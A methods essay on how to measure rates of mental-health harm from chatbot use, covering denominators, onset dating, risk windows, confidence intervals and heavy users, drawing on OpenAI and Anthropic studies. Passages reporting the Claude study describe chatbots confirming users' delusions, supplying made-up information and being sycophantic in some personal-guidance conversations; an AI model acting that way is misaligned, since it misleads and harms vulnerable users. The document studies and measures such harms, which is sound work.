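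Expert reviewers also disagree with one another. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How good this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If each clinician approved half of the replies, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and the clinicians achieved 42–54% of the possible improvement on that. If each approved 80%, chance would give 68%, and they achieved only 9–28%. (Statisticians call this fraction Cohen's kappa.)

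These ratings are of the chatbot's replies, so they don't show how well clinicians agree on whether a user is psychotic or suicidal. A validation study of prevalence would need to measure that. Clinicians might agree more about an explicit suicide plan than about an odd belief that could be a delusion, a religious conviction or a joke. Until OpenAI publishes a figure for this agreement, it is hard to know how far to trust even a careful human check of the classifier.

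### When an episode begins

The onset of harm is harder to date when the harm builds gradually than when it arrives in a single dramatic message. Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that gradual harm is common. Clinicians and press reports describe a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. These users can get worse without anything overtly unsafe appearing in the conversation, because they sleep less, withdraw from other people and use the chatbot compulsively. Most safety tests grade a single reply or the end of a short script. Newer tests tend to use five turns, but harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges, so the tests miss when the risk first appears and how it grows.

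The evidence for this is suggestive. The paper cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations, in which chatbots performed worse over many turns than over one, and OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Both concern the chatbot's performance, while the evidence on how people deteriorate comes mostly from clinical accounts and publicised cases. Cases with very long chat logs make better news stories than those with only a few messages, so publicised cases may overrepresent gradual harm.

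OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that some warning signs make sense only in light of earlier conversations. OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short notes about earlier danger signs, called safety summaries. In its tests of suicide and self-harm scenarios spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39%. If a company gave its classifier the same kind of context, it would probably find more cases even if its users hadn't changed. The notes wouldn't help much with dating when a harm began, though, because OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time.

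An invented user shows how much the date can vary.

| Date | Event | Weeks since joining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Joins the service | 0 |
| 22 March | First mentions a secret mission | 3 |
| 12 April | Is sleeping three hours a night | 6 |
| 10 May | Sends the first message that meets the case definition | 10 |
| 31 May | Enters hospital | 13 |

The choice of date makes little difference to the overall incidence rate, because ten weeks of one person's time are negligible among millions of users, but it matters a great deal for comparisons. If the company replaced its model on 1 May, a March or April date counts the episode against the old model and a May date counts it against the new one. If this user began chatting for six hours a day in mid-April, the long sessions look like a possible cause of an episode that began in May, but they could be a symptom of one that began in March.

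Researchers can't remove this ambiguity, but they can make its effect on the result visible. They could choose the dating rule before seeing the data, record both the earliest sign and the date the user first meets the full definition, and check whether the conclusion depends on which date they use. Morrin and colleagues also suggest measuring how many turns pass before the first high-risk cue under different chatbot settings. That would show precisely when a harm signal first appears, though the illness may have started earlier.

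### After the last message

A chat log ends when the user stops writing, and it looks the same whether the person recovered, switched to another chatbot, entered hospital or died. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the suicide of a woman named Rottenberg, whose mother learned only months later that her daughter had confided in ChatGPT. Her daughter's best friend had asked to see the laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

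Even a complete log is a poor guide to someone's state of mind. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, point out that two people can write similar things in very different mental states. Sometimes the patients at highest risk say the least, and patients who seem out of touch with reality may be no danger to anyone.

A company could fill in some of the missing information by surveying a sample of flagged and unflagged users a month later about their sleep, mood and any treatment. Surveys can reach people who never see a doctor, but they miss users who have died and often get no reply from those in hospital or deep in a delusion. A survey could therefore find fewer harms among flagged users simply because the worst affected didn't reply.

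Health records don't depend on people answering surveys. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected chatbot-related episodes, invite patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, link these to records of hospital admissions, detentions under mental health law, changes in medication and self-harm. This would give much better descriptions of cases but wouldn't by itself give a rate, because the data would include people only after something had gone wrong. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to enrol ordinary users in advance and follow them in the same records.

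Linkage of that kind would also show how many harm outcomes the signals miss. In a hypothetical study, researchers link 10,000 flagged users and 90,000 unflagged users to hospital records. Over the next month, 50 flagged users (0.5%) and nine unflagged users (0.01%) are admitted for psychosis or mania, so flagged users have 50 times the risk. But in a service with a million users, of whom 700 are flagged, these rates imply about 3.5 admissions among flagged users and 100 among everyone else, so the classifier would miss about 97% of admissions.

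People who agree to share both their chats and their medical records may differ from those who refuse, and people with paranoid delusions seem especially likely to refuse. Medical records also miss anyone who never seeks treatment. Severe outcomes are rare, so even a large study would record few of them. If one user in 10,000 is admitted each year (again an invented figure), following 100,000 volunteers for a year would yield about ten cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18. That is enough to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000, but not to detect the effect of a chatbot update that cut admissions by a quarter.

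## Choosing the denominator: users, conversations or time

After deciding which cases to count, a company must choose what to divide them by. It has at least six options, and could use any of them to make its service look safer than it is.

| Denominator | Question | How a company could look better by choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered users | What share of everyone who signed up came to harm? | Abandoned accounts stay in the total and dilute the rate |
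| Weekly active users | How likely is someone who uses the service this week to come to harm? | A chat box built into another product adds people who use it for a minute |
| Messages | How many cases occur per message sent? | Shorter replies spread the same talk over more messages |
| Conversations | How many cases occur per conversation? | Prompts to "start a new chat" split long conversations into several |
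| Hours of use | How many cases occur per hour of chatting? | A more absorbing product adds hours |
| Calendar person-time at risk | How fast do new cases occur while the chatbot could still be affecting people? | A long follow-up after the last chat adds uneventful weeks |

Registered users is the worst of the six denominators for most purposes. If a service has 400 million accounts but only 100 million weekly users, dividing by accounts instead of weekly users cuts the rate by three quarters, even though the amount of harm is the same.

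Weekly active users is a much better denominator, although the company has to say who counts as active. For its research on ChatGPT adoption, OpenAI uses adults who were active in the seven days before the first of each month. A harm rate for that group would leave out teenagers. OpenAI also ranks countries by messages sent per person, so it evidently has the data for other denominators.

The numerator has to match the denominator. *Epidemiology of sports-related concussion in seven US high school and collegiate sports* divides concussed athletes by athlete-seasons, and concussions by sessions played. A chatbot company that divided the number of harmed users by the number of conversations would get a lower figure than one that counted every harmful episode.

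### When two denominators rank services in opposite order

Two invented services show how much the choice can matter.

| | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users | 100 million | 5 million |
| Average hours per user per week | 1 | 10 |
| Total hours per week | 100 million | 50 million |
| Cases per week | 1,000 | 150 |
| Cases per 100,000 user-weeks | 1 | 3 |
| Cases per million hours | 10 | 3 |

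B's harm rate is three times A's per user, but A's is more than three times B's per hour. Both calculations are correct, so each owner can advertise the one that favors its own chatbot.

A health official who wants to know how many of a service's users will be harmed needs the rate per user-week. The rate per hour is more useful for comparing an hour on A with an hour on B, but only if harm rises in proportion to hours and the two services have similar users. B might attract lonelier people, or a few very heavy users might account for most of A's cases, so a fair comparison also has to adjust for the mix of light and heavy users.

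Measuring harm per hour is a problem for products designed to hold people's attention, because the rate can fall even as more people are harmed. Suppose A's owner redesigns it, the average user's time doubles to two hours a week, and weekly cases rise from 1,000 to 1,500. The rate per million hours falls from 10 to 7.5, although 500 more people come to harm every week.

Road safety researchers face the same choice of denominator. *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode* (Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw, 2012) reports death rates in England for 2007–2009. Among men, there were 61 deaths per billion kilometres walked, 37 per billion cycled and 3.8 per billion driven. At the average speeds used in the paper, these rates are equivalent to about 0.26 deaths per million hours of walking, 0.45 of cycling and 0.15 of driving. Switching from distance to time shrinks the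 ratio between the highest and lowest rates from sixteen to three, and moves cycling's rate above walking's.

Mindell and colleagues prefer time as the denominator, partly because, according to surveys in many countries, people travel for about an hour a day whatever transport they use. This argument doesn't carry over well to chatbots, because time spent chatting isn't fixed. If a chatbot harms people partly by keeping them talking all night, dividing by hours understates the harm.

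Sports medicine has a unit that resembles the user-week, the *athlete-exposure*, defined as one athlete taking part in one practice or match, however long it lasts. Danielsen, Gompers and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of athlete-exposures as a construct for comparisons of injury rates*, criticise its use for comparing knee injuries in women and men. Injuries can be up to ten times as frequent in matches as in training, and women's teams may train less for each match they play. Matches then make up more of their exposure, which raises their overall rate even if each match and each practice is equally dangerous for both sexes. They cite an analysis of footballers in which the same share of women and men got injured, yet the women's rate per unit of time was twice as high. They also report that, in one check, a common way of counting athlete-exposures overstated teams' real participation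 by 27%.

Some hours of chatbot use are riskier than others. Suppose half of a service's hours are personal conversations, half are coding, and all the harm comes from the personal half. If coding hours triple and personal hours stay the same, total hours double and the harm rate per hour halves, even though the personal conversations are as dangerous as before.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

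Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has published some of the best data on harm signals in real use, and its denominator is conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*:

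- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. In severe cases, Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments over to Claude, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner.

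Anthropic estimates that severe potential for reality distortion occurs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgment distortion in roughly 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in roughly 1 in 6,000. These rates count signals of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations. Some had ended relationships, for example, or confronted supposed conspirators. They found signs that users had acted on action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, often from people who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

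With about 1,100 conversations at the severe level of reality distortion, chance would move the rate by only about 6% either way. Errors in the ratings could matter much more. In a check on 50 conversations, Opus matched a human labeller's level exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe, so if Opus rated one truly moderate conversation in ten as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe total. The first filter could also cause an undercount, because it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

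The mix of topics also affects the overall rate. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. If more programmers joined, Claude's rate per conversation would fall even if its relationship advice stayed the same.

The study uses a different denominator for its trend over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

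This rise is hard to interpret. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it continued gradually over several months, so the releases can't easily explain all of it. High-risk topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

The denominator could also have shrunk. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model halves those complaints, the total falls to 800 and the rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, even though there are still only 20 disempowering conversations. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

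### From conversations to people

A rate per conversation doesn't say how many people are affected. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to the next. Converting their rate into a weekly share of users takes two more numbers:

share of users affected = share of conversations affected × conversations per user ÷ affected conversations per affected user

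Suppose the average user has ten conversations a week and 1 in 1,300 conversations is severe. If nobody has more than one severe conversation a week, about 0.77% of users are affected. If affected users average five severe conversations each, the share falls to 0.15%, and if they average thirty, it falls to 0.03%. In a service with a million weekly users, that is about 7,700, 1,500 and 260 people respectively.

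Some clustering seems very likely. Anthropic reports in its summary that the patterns most often involve people who repeatedly seek Claude's guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions. Use is also very uneven. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. People who used it on more days also had more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. Individuals changed their habits very little. An average of ten conversations a week could therefore come from many people who have two or three and a few who have a hundred, and the same few might be the heavy users every week.

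Converting from users to conversations is just as uncertain as the reverse. Mengesha and colleagues based their count of conversations about suicide on OpenAI's weekly percentage of users, but they acknowledge that one user may have several such conversations and that one long conversation may count in more than one week.

A conversation isn't a standard amount of exposure either. Some of the severe conversations in the Claude study ran to 200 exchanges or more, while other people open a new chat for every question. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that chatbots behaved more worryingly as simulated conversations went on, so one chat of 200 turns may be riskier than forty chats of five turns. Encouraging users to start new chats might then make them safer, but it would also increase the number of conversations, so the rate per conversation would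 fall by more than the number of people harmed.

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), came closer to counting people. It sampled a million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000, so more than a third of the original sample came from people who were already in it. The study still reports results per conversation. For example, Claude was sycophantic (excessively agreeable) in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships.

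Filtering stops one prolific user from dominating the results, but it doesn't produce a weekly rate per user. If someone has 50 conversations in a week and one is severe, picking one at random will miss it 98% of the time. To get that rate, Anthropic would have to sample users, rate all of each user's conversations for the week, and count the users who had at least one severe conversation. Its automated tools could presumably do this without anyone reading the chats, though Anthropic would have to link conversations by user.

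### Harm after the last chat

Someone may attempt suicide three days after last opening a chatbot. A company that counted only harm during a chat would miss this case, and one that counted only harm to people active that week might miss it too. Calendar person-time can include such cases if researchers set a *risk window*, the period after use during which they still count the person as at risk and count any harm that occurs.

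Drug researchers face the same choice. *Serious Infection Following Anti–Tumor Necrosis Factor α Therapy* gives the example of a patient who takes an arthritis drug for 15 months and has serious infections at 14, 17 and 23 months. Researchers count only the first infection if the window for counting infections closes when treatment stops, the first two if it closes three months later, and all three if they use an "ever taken drug" window.

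A longer window also adds person-time to the denominator. In an invented example, 100,000 people each use a chatbot for ten weeks and then stop.

| Risk window | Cases | Person-weeks at risk | Cases per million person-weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends at the last chat | 20 | 1.0 million | 20 |
| Ends 4 weeks later | 32 | 1.4 million | 23 |
| Ends 26 weeks later | 43 | 3.6 million | 12 |

In this example, the rate was highest just after people stopped, at 30 per million person-weeks, and then dropped to 5. The shortest window misses the worst period, and the longest buries it under 22 quiet weeks. A company that wanted a low rate would pick the longest window, which also finds the most cases. (The peak after the last chat wouldn't prove that the chatbot was to blame, since people in a crisis may stop writing because of the crisis.)

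For drugs, researchers can often base the window on how long the substance stays in the body. *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* describes a study of falls among people taking the sedative flurazepam, in which doses more than ten days old had no effect. In a study of steroids and infection, doses taken up to two and a half years earlier still affected risk. Nobody knows the right window for a chatbot, and it probably differs between harms. A few weeks might be reasonable for a suicidal crisis, but a delusion that grew over months of chatting could lead to a hospital admission long after the last message.

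As with the date of onset, researchers can choose a main window in advance and then report the results for others. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* did this for a rare nerve disorder, using a main window of six weeks after vaccination and further analyses at four and two weeks. The choice of window can hide a real effect. *A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series, case-crossover design* simulated a drug that tripled the risk and tested three study methods. When the window was much too short, one method found no effect, while the other two were nearly right. A window that was much too long biased all three.

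Shortening the window can also mean fewer missed harms but more false alarms. When *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* cut the window from 30 days to 15 in a test on US insurance data, sensitivity rose by 5.8% but specificity fell by 7.3%. The shorter window was worse for some side effects that build up slowly, because they were more common in the second half of the month.

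Long windows also hide differences in how much people use a chatbot. With a 28-day window, someone who opens the service once every four weeks counts as at risk all year, just like someone who uses it all day. Calendar time therefore shows how quickly cases arise among users but not how much those users chat, so researchers would also need to record hours of use.

### Uncertainty, and what zero cases can show

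A rate that rests on a handful of cases needs an interval that shows the role of chance. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at a constant average rate. The exact 95% interval runs from the expected number of cases at which seeing *x* or more would have a probability of 2.5%, to the number at which seeing *x* or fewer would have that probability. *Standardized mortality ratio in adults with congenital heart disease* calculates such intervals with the Garwood method, which uses the chi-square distribution:

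lower limit = ½ χ²(0.025; 2*x*)

upper limit = ½ χ²(0.975; 2*x* + 2)

Here χ²(*p*; *d*) is the value that a chi-square variable with *d* degrees of freedom stays below with probability *p*. Most spreadsheets can calculate it. Dividing both limits by the person-time gives the interval for the rate.

Suppose a study finds 4 cases in 200,000 person-years, a rate of 2 per 100,000. The 95% confidence limits for the count are 1.09 and 10.24 cases, so the interval for the rate is about 0.5 to 5.1 per 100,000 person-years. It extends further above the estimate than below it because there are so few cases. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors would give 0.04 to 4.0, which is too low at both ends.

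The intervals for services A and B are narrow. A's rate is 0.94 to 1.06 cases per 100,000 user-weeks, and B's is 2.5 to 3.5. A's rate per million hours is 9.4 to 10.6, and B's is again 2.5 to 3.5. The reversal isn't due to chance, and collecting more data wouldn't settle which service is worse.

These intervals are too narrow if cases come in clusters, for example because one faulty update harms many people in the same week. They also don't account for classifier errors or unrecorded cases. The exact method works only for simple rates. Rates adjusted to a standard mix of ages are weighted sums, and *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* notes that no exact interval is known for them. The same would apply to rates adjusted to a standard mix of light and heavy users.

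If a study finds no cases at all, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit. At a true rate *r*, the chance of seeing no cases in *N* person-years is e^(−*rN*). This falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 3/*N*. (This is a one-sided bound. The upper end of the two-sided exact interval is about 3.7/*N*.)

Suppose a company follows 20,000 volunteers for six months and none is admitted to hospital with psychosis. That is 10,000 person-years of follow-up, so the true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000 person-years. At that rate, there would be 30,000 admissions among 100 million people who used the service all year.

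*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, when a study reports zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many people they followed for how long. The rule can be adjusted for thoroughness. If the volunteers' records would show only half of all admissions, the bound doubles from 3/*N* to 6/*N*.

The bound isn't an estimate of the rate, and in a small study it can be far above the true rate. Even so, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the guidance from drug regulators is to prefer it to frequencies based on voluntary reports when a side effect never appeared in trials.

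### Several accounts and several chatbots

All the rates per person assume that a company can identify individual people. Suppose 800,000 people hold a million accounts and 80 of them come to harm. The rate is 10 per 100,000 people but 8 per 100,000 accounts. Shared family accounts cause the opposite error. Total hours and messages don't depend on how many accounts people have, which is an advantage of using them as denominators.

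Identifying people is harder without a login. Hicke and Tomlinson could recognise Bing Copilot users from account logins and cookies. For WildChat, a public collection of conversations, they had only scrambled IP addresses, which they call far less reliable. An office can share one address, and one person may have different addresses at home and at work. To remove shared networks, they dropped addresses with more than 161 conversations or with more than three countries, states or languages. This was reasonable for studying typical use, but it removed about a fifth of conversations. In a study of harm, a similar cut-off could also exclude some of the heaviest users.

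People who use several chatbots can also distort harm counts and rates. Suppose three services have the same 10 million weekly users, 100 of whom are harmed in a given week. If every company learns of every case, each can truthfully report 1 case per 100,000 user-weeks. Adding the three reports gives 300 cases among 30 million users, so the rate is still right but the number of people harmed is three times too high. If each case instead appears only in the records of the chatbot the person used last, the combined count is right, but each company's rate is on average only a third of the true one.

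The people most at risk may also be especially likely to move between services. Sharma and colleagues found that some of the users most attached to Claude had plans to carry their AI companion's identity over to other platforms. If such a person moves to another chatbot in May and is hospitalized in June, the first company would see them as a user who left in good health, and the second as a new user who fell ill within weeks.

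No company can resolve this from its own logs. A study that recruited people rather than accounts could ask them, or record with their consent, which chatbots they used each week. It could then report separate rates for weeks with one service, weeks with several and weeks soon after a switch. Until such data exist, applying one company's rate to the whole market is risky. Mengesha and colleagues did this with OpenAI's percentages, and note that any resulting error grew as OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over 2024 and 2025.

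## Heavy users and long sessions

A harm rate per user-week gives a week of light use the same weight as a week of heavy use. The size of the resulting error depends on how unevenly people use chatbots, which most published figures don't show because they are averages.

Geo News reported that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but very different patterns of use could produce that average. If 98 teenagers used it for 10 minutes a day and two used it for four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes, and the two heavy users would account for about a third of the total time. If all 100 teenagers instead chatted for 100 minutes once a week, the average would be almost the same.

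The same news report gives no time window for the figure of under 2% of teenagers who chat for over three hours straight. If 2% have such a session on any given day, the share who have one in a given month could be anywhere from 2% to 60%, depending on how often the same teenagers repeat. If 2% is the monthly share, the daily share could be below 0.1%.

Who counts as a teenager also matters. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI places people in its teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. If the usage figures cover only those accounts, they leave out teenagers whom OpenAI treats as adults.

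Surveys such as Pew's avoid that problem, but they measure how often people use chatbots rather than how long each session lasts. About three in ten US teenagers use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports from the same data that 12% use them several times a day and 4% "almost constantly". These answers cover all chatbots combined, and someone who checks one forty times a day for a minute each time might well choose "almost constantly" without ever having a long session.

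Use varied widely even in an experiment that asked everyone for the same daily minimum. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The 981 people who finished averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1.0 to 27.7 minutes.

Heavy use does not imply emotional use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to detect emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

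### How active the flagged users are

OpenAI's October 2025 percentages give a rough idea of whether people who show signs of psychosis or mania are heavy users. The shares of messages and of users that it published are related:

share of messages flagged ÷ share of users flagged = fraction of those users' messages that are flagged × their relative activity

*Relative activity* is the number of messages they send divided by the number the average user sends. For psychosis or mania, the left side is 0.01% ÷ 0.07%, or about 1/7. We don't know either factor on the right, but choosing a value for one determines the other. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT at about 2.5 billion messages a day and 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or roughly 25 messages per user per week. The last column of the table uses these figures.

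| Fraction of these users' messages that show signs | Activity relative to the average user | Messages per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5 | 0.7 times | 18 |
| 1 in 7 | 1 times | 25 |
| 1 in 20 | 2.9 times | 71 |
| 1 in 100 | 14 times | 360 |

If one in twenty of their messages shows signs, these users are about three times as active as average. OpenAI rounded the message share to 0.01%, so the true value could be between 0.005% and 0.015%, and the multiple between 1.4 and 4.3. Rounding in the 0.07% widens this range slightly. The same calculation for emotional reliance gives a ratio of 1/5, so those users are four times as active as average if one in twenty of their messages shows signs.

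The one-in-twenty figure is a guess. If these users write about little besides the flagged topic, they may be no more active than other users. The published figures imply that each of them sends about 3.6 flagged messages a week in every row, but they don't show how many other messages these users send.

Even if flagged users are three times as active as average, that wouldn't show that heavy use is dangerous. Each extra message is another chance to reveal an existing problem or set off a false alarm, so flagged users would tend to be more active than average even if heavy use did no harm.

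### Modelling a hazard that rises with use

When the hazard rises with hours of use, a service's average rate may describe almost none of its users. A rate of 10 cases per 100,000 user-weeks could combine a rate of 1 among light users with a rate of 40 among heavy users. The average can also rise because more people have become heavy users, even if the risk at each level of use hasn't changed.

The simplest remedy is to divide user-weeks into bands and calculate a rate for each. Here is an invented example:

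| Band | Average hours per week | Cases per 100,000 user-weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 |
| Heavy | 30 | 40 |

*Poisson regression* does the same job but can also take account of age, country and the version of the chatbot. With only the bands in it, the model is

log(expected cases) = log(user-weeks) + *a* + *b* × medium + *c* × heavy

where "medium" is 1 for user-weeks in the medium band and 0 otherwise, and "heavy" works the same way. The first term, log(user-weeks), is the *exposure offset*. It has no coefficient to estimate, so twice as many user-weeks always means twice as many expected cases. The model then estimates rates rather than counts. In the example, e^*a* is the light users' rate of 1 per 100,000, e^*b* is 4 and e^*c* is 40.

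Researchers could put hours into the model directly instead of using bands, but then they have to choose the shape of the curve. If the log of the rate rises in a straight line with hours, each extra hour multiplies the rate by the same factor. In the invented rates, however, each extra hour raises the rate by about 41% between 1 and 5 hours and by about 10% between 5 and 30 hours. A straight line would therefore overestimate the risk at some levels of use and underestimate it at others, while bands or a flexible curve would capture this change.

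People who use a chatbot for the same number of hours also differ in how vulnerable they are. In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Suppose 10% of heavy users average five episodes of self-harm a year and the rest have none. The mean is 0.5 episodes per person, but the variance is 2.75, so the Poisson confidence interval would need to be about 2.3 times as wide. *Negative binomial regression* adds a parameter for this extra variation.

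For harms that can happen only once, such as a first psychotic episode, the equivalent is a *frailty model*, which multiplies each person's hazard by an unobserved personal factor. Without that factor, an analyst might see the hazard fall over a year of heavy use and conclude that people adapt to the chatbot, when in fact the most vulnerable people had their first episodes early, leaving only less vulnerable people at risk.

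Hours of use also change over time, so researchers should classify each week rather than each person. Suppose someone chats for two hours a week for eight weeks, then 30 hours a week for four, and becomes a case at the end of week 12. They add eight weeks to the light band, and four weeks and one case to the heavy band. Averaging over all twelve weeks gives about 11 hours a week, which would probably put both the person and the case in the medium band. Labelling the person a heavy user from the start would count the eight light weeks as heavy use, making heavy use look safer than it is.

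A harm can interrupt someone's chatbot use, so their hours in the week it happens may understate their usual use. Someone who enters hospital on a Tuesday may have only two days of chatting that week and look like a light user. Using the previous week's hours, or the average of the previous four weeks, avoids this.

### Comparing services with different mixes of users

Suppose two services, C and D, both have the band rates in the example, but D has many more heavy users.

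| Band | Cases per 100,000 user-weeks | C's share of user-weeks | D's share of user-weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 1 | 80% | 40% |
| Medium | 4 | 18% | 40% |
| Heavy | 40 | 2% | 20% |
| **Whole service** | | **2.3 cases** | **10 cases** |

The last row gives each service's *crude rate*, which is its cases divided by its user-weeks. For C, this is 0.80 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 + 0.02 × 40 = 2.32 per 100,000 user-weeks. D's crude rate is more than four times as high, even though the risk to a light user is the same on both services, as is the risk to a heavy user. Heavy users account for about a third of C's cases and 80% of D's.

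*Standardisation* recalculates both rates as if the services had the same mix of users. With a mix halfway between the two (60% light, 29% medium and 11% heavy), both rates are 6.2. This figure is meaningful only for the comparison, because neither service has that mix.

Dividing cases by hours would also remove most of the gap here, leaving C with 1.0 cases per 100,000 hours and D with 1.2. This works only because harm in the example rises roughly in proportion to hours.

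The choice of mix doesn't matter when the services' band rates are identical, but when they differ it can determine which service has the lower standardised rate. Suppose a third service, E, has rates of 2, 6 and 20, so it is worse than C for light and medium users and better for heavy ones. E's standardised rate is higher than C's with C's mix (3.1 against 2.3) but lower with D's mix (7.2 against 10). A company could choose whichever mix favours its product, so it should publish the band rates as well.

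The usage bands need to be narrow at the top. If "heavy" means anything over 14 hours a week, heavy users might average 18 hours on one service and 50 on another, and standardisation would not adjust for the difference.

A small service may have too few cases to estimate a reliable rate for each band. Its analysts can instead apply a larger service's band rates to their own mix of users and compare the expected number of cases with the actual number. For a million user-weeks with D's mix, the rates above give 100 expected cases. If 130 occur, the service has 1.3 times as many cases as expected for its users' hours.

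### When the design causes the heavy use

Adjusting for hours is open to the same objection as dividing by them. If D has more heavy users because its designers gave it a flattering personality and frequent notifications, the adjustment removes the extra cases those design choices caused, and D appears as safe as C.

Suppose D once had the same mix of users as C, and a redesign gave it the mix it has now. Its crude rate would have risen from 2.3 to 10 per 100,000 user-weeks, while its standardised rate stayed the same. The redesign would have harmed about 8 more people per 100,000 user-weeks, all through longer use.

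There is some experimental evidence that a chatbot's design affects how long people chat. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more emotionally engaging voice. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, neutral voice users 5.6, and engaging voice users 6.2. Voice users may have chatted longer than text users partly because talking is slower than reading, but that can't explain the gap between the two voices. The study paid people to chat for at least five minutes a day, so that gap, only about 11%, could be larger or smaller when people choose how long to chat.

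The trial's own analysis is open to the same objection. When Fang and colleagues controlled for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. But the voices had increased the time people spent. Six minutes a day is well above average for text but ordinary for the engaging voice, so comparing people with equal time compares unusually keen text users with typical voice users. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text would look worse even if it did no harm. Comparing the randomised groups without adjusting for time would give the whole effect of the voice.

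Which rate to publish depends on the question:

- To show how many users a service harms, or whether a redesign increased the total, a company should publish the crude rate.
- To show whether a new model is safer for someone who uses it as much as before, it should publish the rate adjusted for hours.
- To compare services, or to report progress after both the model and the pattern of use have changed, it should publish both, along with the share of user-weeks in each band.

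The third case will be common. If D's redesign had also cut the rate in every band by a quarter, its adjusted rate would have fallen by 25% while its crude rate rose from 2.3 to 7.5. A press release that reported only the 25% fall would be accurate but very misleading.

Neither rate shows why people are heavy users. A companion app may attract people who were already lonely and would have chatted for hours on any service. Separating the effect of whom the app attracts from the effect of its design requires randomly assigning similar people to different designs.

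### What the four-week trial shows about hours

The trial by Fang and colleagues, which MIT and OpenAI ran together, randomised the mode (text or one of the two voices) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), but not the hours of use. Everyone had the same five-minute minimum, and participants decided how much longer to chat. The trial is nonetheless often cited as evidence that more use causes more harm.

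At the end of the four weeks, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The analysis controlled for age, gender and each person's earlier score on the same measure. The association was strongest for emotional dependence.

Phang and colleagues, in their companion report, divided the participants into ten groups by total usage time. The groups with the most use had statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in emotional dependence. Across all participants, the correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change (0.22 squared).

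This is decent evidence of an association at low doses, but much weaker evidence about the users who cause the most concern. The heaviest participant averaged under 28 minutes a day, or a little over three hours a week. The teenagers in OpenAI's 2% exceed that in one sitting. Extending the trial's trend to someone who chats for six hours a day would be guesswork, because the trend could steepen or flatten anywhere in between.

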